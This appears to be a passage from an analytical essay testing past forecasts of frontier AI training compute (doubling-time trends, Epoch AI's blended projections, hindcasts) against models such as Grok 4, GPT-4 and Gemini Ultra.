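If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, as in OpenAI's trend, it would have doubled 27 more times between AlphaGo Zero and July 2025. Starting from OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the projection reaches 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 45,000 times (4.7 OOMs) the compute used to train Grok 4. At Lohn and Musser's price of $450 per petaflop/s-day, that run would cost about $118 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy.

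AlphaGo Zero affects this projection twice, because it sets both the starting level and the growth rate. Epoch AI once listed AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master as the first models above 10²³ FLOP. On its newer figure for AlphaGo Zero, compute doubled only every 5.8 months after AlexNet, and extending that rate gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for July 2025, which is 12 times too low. The same two models therefore give a huge overestimate or a moderate underestimate, depending on how one counts AlphaGo Zero's compute. (Combining the 3.4-month rate with the newer starting level gives an overestimate of about 200 times, but that calculation uses two incompatible figures for the same model.)

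Grok 4's compute is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and cost $490 million, based on details of Grok 3 and often vague statements from xAI. To reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those hours, the chips would have to average about 57% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That is higher than the 30–50% typical of large runs, though 8-bit arithmetic could explain it. At 40%, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A threefold error in either direction would still leave the doubling time since AlexNet between 4.9 and 5.4 months, but the doubling time since GPT-3, a shorter span, could be anywhere from 5.0 to 6.8 months.

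The comparison date also matters, because the record for training compute rises in jumps. Measured from GPT-3, the record's average doubling time was 7.7 months on the day before Grok 3's release in February 2025 and 5.6 months a day later. If no training run has used more compute than Grok 4's by November 2026, the doubling time will have risen to 7.2 months.

### The same starting point with different eras

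Comparing eras is fairer when every projection starts from the same model. Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia language model from October 2021, used 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. It came out just before Sevilla and colleagues published their three growth rates, so Grok 4 wasn't in the data for any of the fits and can be used to test them.

| Data behind the growth rate | Doubling time | Projection for July 2025 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
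|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone models, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 4 × 10²⁴ | 135 times too low |
| Large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25 times too low |
| All milestone models, 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 times too low |
| OpenAI's chart, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 8 × 10²⁷ | 16 times too high |

The rate for large-scale models projected the largest training run far less accurately than the rate for milestone models in general, although it seems the more suitable of the two. Even the fast end of its 95% interval, a doubling time of 7.7 months, gives a projection ten times too low. Sevilla and colleagues had fitted it to only 16 models, including some of the Go-playing systems with disputed estimates. The milestone fit used more data over a longer period, and its 2.2-fold error is within the uncertainty about Grok 4's training compute.

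### A projection that blends two eras

Nobody expected the fast growth to last forever. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla, 2022) therefore assumes that compute grows at the deep learning rate for a while and then gradually returns to a rate close to Moore's law. It mixes the two growth rates with a weighted geometric mean:

g* = g_new^w × g_old^(1 − w),

where g_new is the growth rate since 2010, g_old is the earlier rate and w is the weight on the newer one. If compute doubles every 5.7 months in one era and every 20.6 in the other, equal weights give 10.8 months. An ordinary average of the two growth rates would give 8.9 months, so the geometric mean leans towards the slower era.

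For the old rate, Besiroglu and colleagues took the geometric mean of their estimate from pre-2010 models and a 20-month doubling time. They explain that they deliberately made the rate more precise because Moore's law is better established than their few early models could show. In effect, they used outside knowledge as a prior.

The weight falls with time according to

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (R − 2022)²)),

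where R is the "reversion date". The text says that w equals one half at that date, but the printed formula gives e^(−1/2), or 0.61. It doesn't reach one half until 18% more time has passed. Replacing the 2 in the denominator with 1 ÷ ln 2 would correct this. For a reversion date of 2030, the printed formula gives these growth rates:

| Year | Weight on the new rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
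| 2022 | 1.00 | 5.7 months |
| 2026 | 0.88 | 6.6 months |
| 2030 | 0.61 | 9.5 months |
| 2038 | 0.14 | 17.3 months |

Besiroglu and colleagues chose reversion dates by repeating Carey's calculation of how long spending could keep up, using the six-month doubling time instead of OpenAI's 3.4 months.

| Scenario | Time for the cost of compute to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
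|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very few | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 3 | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | 18 years | 0.05 |

The weights are the authors' best guesses. Each scenario is a distribution of dates, and the weighted average of the central dates is 2031. The authors then simulated 10,000 paths, drawing a reversion date for each and refitting both growth rates to random resamples of the models.

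Besiroglu and colleagues wanted to know when training runs might reach the amounts of compute that Cotra's 2020 report, using comparisons with biology, suggested could be enough for transformative AI. Starting from 10^24 FLOP in 2022, training runs would reach the median of those amounts, about 10^34.4 FLOP, in about 2038 at the deep learning rate alone and in about 2081 at the older rate alone, which doubles compute every 20 months. The blended projection gives August 2046, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060. Besiroglu and colleagues call these results projections rather than predictions, and they thought growth after a reversion from the deep learning rate would probably be slower than the older rate, because Moore's law might break down.

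The printed formula doesn't fully explain the published results. The median path still doubles every 14 months in the 2070s, decades after nearly all the reversion dates. The formula would give a doubling time of more than 20 months by then, so the simulations may have used a different weight.

### Why was the projection for 2025 too low?

Besiroglu and colleagues projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Training Grok 4 took 6.3 times the central figure and 3.6 times the top of the range.

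Part of the gap comes from the dates being compared. If the 2025 figures refer to January, they were correct at the time, when the record was Gemini Ultra's 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, no known model passed 10²⁶ until Grok 3 in February. Interpolating between the projection's figures for 2025 and 2030 raises the central value for July 2025 to about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the top of the range to 3.1 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 is still above the range, but only by a factor of 1.6.

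The range was also too narrow for a forecast of one model. It included uncertainty about the growth rates and the reversion date, but not the scatter of individual runs around the trend. If the range spans two standard deviations either way, adding an independent scatter of a third of an order of magnitude would widen it to about 3 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, a range that includes Grok 4.

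The assumed return to slower growth contributed little to the error. Even with a 2030 reversion date, the printed weight would have lowered the July 2025 projection by only about 20%. Grok 4 is therefore mainly a test of the deep learning-era growth rate and provides almost no evidence about whether the blending was a good idea.

The projection's central figure for 2025 implies a starting level of about 10²⁴ FLOP at the beginning of 2022. Later record runs were above the central line from that starting level: GPT-4 by a factor of 3.6 in March 2023, Gemini Ultra by 3.0 in December 2023, Grok 3 by 3.7 in February 2025 and Grok 4 by 3.2 in July 2025. The gap opened before GPT-4's release and then hardly changed, so the projected growth rate was about right from 2023 onward, but the projected level was too low. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the error, because each was measured on the day of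 a new record. By January 2025, the record had not changed for 13 months and was below the central line by a factor of 1.6.

Much of the growth came from buying more chips. Epoch AI's table lists 4,480 chips for Megatron-Turing NLG and 200,000 for Grok 4, a 45-fold increase. Total compute rose about 580-fold, so the remaining factor of 13 came from faster chips, longer runs and changes in utilisation. Past compute gives no basis for predicting that a company like xAI, founded in 2023, would build an exceptionally large cluster within two years.

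### Epoch's check against GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

In its May 2024 update, Epoch AI tested its recommended growth rates of 4× and 5× a year by projecting training compute forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4× a year gives about 10²⁵ FLOP at GPT-4's release and 4 × 10²⁵ at Gemini Ultra's, while 5× gives about 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. The training compute of both models falls between the two projections, and Epoch concluded that the rates describe recent trends accurately.

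This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch fitted the rates to data that a forecaster in 2020 would not have had, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and other models released after GPT-3. Epoch also fitted its trends using only models released before June 2020, which gave 3.2× a year for notable models (90% interval: 2.7× to 3.8×) and 6.9× for frontier models (5.9× to 8.0×). The next table shows what all four rates imply. Grok 4 came out after Epoch's update.

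| Growth a year from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) | Grok 4, July 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2×, notable models to June 2020 | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 4×, fitted to May 2024 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 5×, fitted to May 2024 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 6.9×, frontier models to June 2020 | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 6.1 × 10²⁷ |
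| Epoch AI's estimate | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

For GPT-4, the rate for notable models gives a projection 2.6 times too low and the rate for frontier models one 3.3 times too high. Epoch AI calls this wider range reasonably consistent with what happened, which is fair for GPT-4. But five years after GPT-3 the two projections differ by a factor of 50, and the frontier rate overshoots Grok 4 by a factor of 12. (Epoch's text also describes 5× a year as similar to frontier growth before 2020, although its own fit to those years gives 6.9×.)

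The choice of models therefore mattered as much as the choice of years. In 2020, someone who wanted to predict the largest training run would naturally have used the frontier trend, which did slightly worse than the trend for notable models on GPT-4 and clearly worse on the two later models. The geometric mean of the two growth rates, 4.7× a year, gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, within 15% of Epoch's estimate. Averaging the two rates would have been a sensible hedge, but this close agreement is luck.

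The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are too rough to distinguish growth of 4× a year from 5×. Epoch AI labels both "low-precision". It inferred Gemini Ultra's compute partly from the model's benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Epoch's estimates can also change. It lists Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on one page and 3.5 × 10²⁶ in its model table.

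A proper test of the 2024 rates starts from Gemini Ultra, the largest model known at the time. Growth of 4× and 5× a year gives 4.5 × 10²⁶ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4's 5.0 × 10²⁶ lies between them. But the result again depends on the comparison date. Just before Grok 3 came out, the slower projection was five times the record, and by November 2026 it is almost six times Grok 4's compute.

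The current gap could close, or it could turn out not to exist, because the largest known run is only a lower limit on the size of the largest actual run. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but these comparisons can include a larger run only once someone can estimate its compute.

### Testing start dates on past forecasts

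Checking one projection against one model cannot show which start date or half-life works best, because a different release date can change the answer. A hindcast repeats the test from many past dates. For each date, the analyst fits the trend using only the data available then, projects it forward by a fixed period, such as three years, and records the error as a difference in logarithms. The projection dates are one year apart. After doing this for every candidate window and half-life, the analyst compares their typical errors with each other and with the error of a simple benchmark, such as Moore's law. A more complicated rule is worth using only if it predicts better than the benchmark.

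The table below applies this to the largest training run in Epoch AI's data at the end of each year from 2007 to 2025. It covers eight three-year forecasts, one made at the end of each year from 2015 to 2022. For the windows, the growth rate is the total rise in the record divided by the number of years. For the half-lives, it is an average of the yearly rises since 2007, with older rises given less weight.

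| Growth rate used | Typical (root-mean-square) error in OOMs | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Last 3 years | 1.06 | 12 |
| Last 5 years | 0.51 | 3.2 |
| Last 8 years | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| All years since 2012 | 0.80 | 6.3 |
| All years since 2007 | 0.73 | 5.4 |
| Half-life of 1 year | 0.95 | 8.8 |
| Half-life of 3 years | 0.61 | 4.1 |
| Benchmark: doubling every 2 years | 1.36 | 23 |
| Doubling every 6 months (known only in hindsight) | 0.44 | 2.8 |

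Every method beats Moore's law. The three-year window and the one-year half-life are the next worst, because one large model can dominate them. For example, the record rose 3.4 OOMs in the three years to the end of 2016. The three-year window projected the same rise over the next three years, but the record grew by only 1.2 OOMs.

The five-year window has the lowest error, but its lead over the eight-year window depends on one doubtful entry. Epoch's table lists Google's FLAN at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times its figure for LaMDA, the model family that FLAN came from. Replacing FLAN with the next-largest model of 2021, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, changes the errors to 0.52 OOMs for the five-year window and 0.47 for the eight-year window.

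Even projections that use the six-month doubling time, which nobody knew in 2015, are typically off by a factor of almost three. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from the irregular timing of record training runs, and no choice of fitting window could remove it.

This exercise also makes the forecasts look more accurate than they would have been, because it uses today's compute estimates. At the end of 2017, a forecaster would have believed that AlphaGo Zero had used 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. With that figure, the five-year window gives a projection for the end of 2020 that is about 450 times too high, rather than 3.4 times too high with the current figures. A strict hindcast would use the estimates, list of models and inclusion rule as they stood at each date. A citation threshold, for instance, can admit a model years after its release, which gives the hindcast information that no forecaster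 had at the time.

### How error grows with the forecast horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies. They modelled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks never fade. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation σ, and the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the squared error τ years ahead averages

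σ² × (τ + τ² ÷ m).

The first term comes from the τ yearly shocks after the forecast, whose variances add up to τσ². The second comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which has variance σ² ÷ m. This error repeats every year, so over τ years it contributes τ²σ² ÷ m. The next table gives the typical forecast error in multiples of σ.

| Window | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
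|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 10 years | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 20 years | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Growth rate known exactly | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Window length has little effect on next year's forecast but a considerable effect on a ten-year one. The two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon equals the window length. The formula assumes that the drift never changes, so it includes no penalty for using data from an old era.

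Farmer and Lafond allowed for correlation between successive shocks. Positive correlation makes long forecasts less accurate than the simple formula implies. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility, the forecast errors of very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution.

For compute records, by contrast, the formula overestimated the error. Their yearly changes since 2013 have a standard deviation of 0.64 OOMs, so the formula predicts a typical error of 1.4 OOMs for a three-year forecast from a five-year window, but the hindcast error was only 0.51 OOMs. The error was smaller because a quiet year or two usually follows a big jump, so the shocks largely cancel and the record stayed near a steady trend line over these years. The correlation between one year's change and the next is about −0.6. This is encouraging for medium-term forecasts, though 13 yearly changes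 are too few to rule out slower drift in the trend itself.

Farmer and Lafond pooled 53 technologies, which gave them thousands of forecasts to score. AI compute has only one history, and the eight forecasts above overlap so much that they contain only about three separate tests. The forecasts made in 2015, 2018 and 2021 do not overlap, and their typical error is 0.16 OOMs with the five-year window and 0.76 with the eight-year window. For the forecasts made in 2016, 2019 and 2022, the errors are 0.70 and 0.53, so the eight-year window is more accurate.

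Splitting the data by company would add forecasts but little independent evidence. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest models grew about 5× a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7× at Meta. All three companies are affected by the same chip generations and investment booms, so a surprise such as the surge of 2023 would affect all their forecasts at once. Shorter horizons would also provide more tests, but a window that predicts next year's record well may not suit a five-year forecast.
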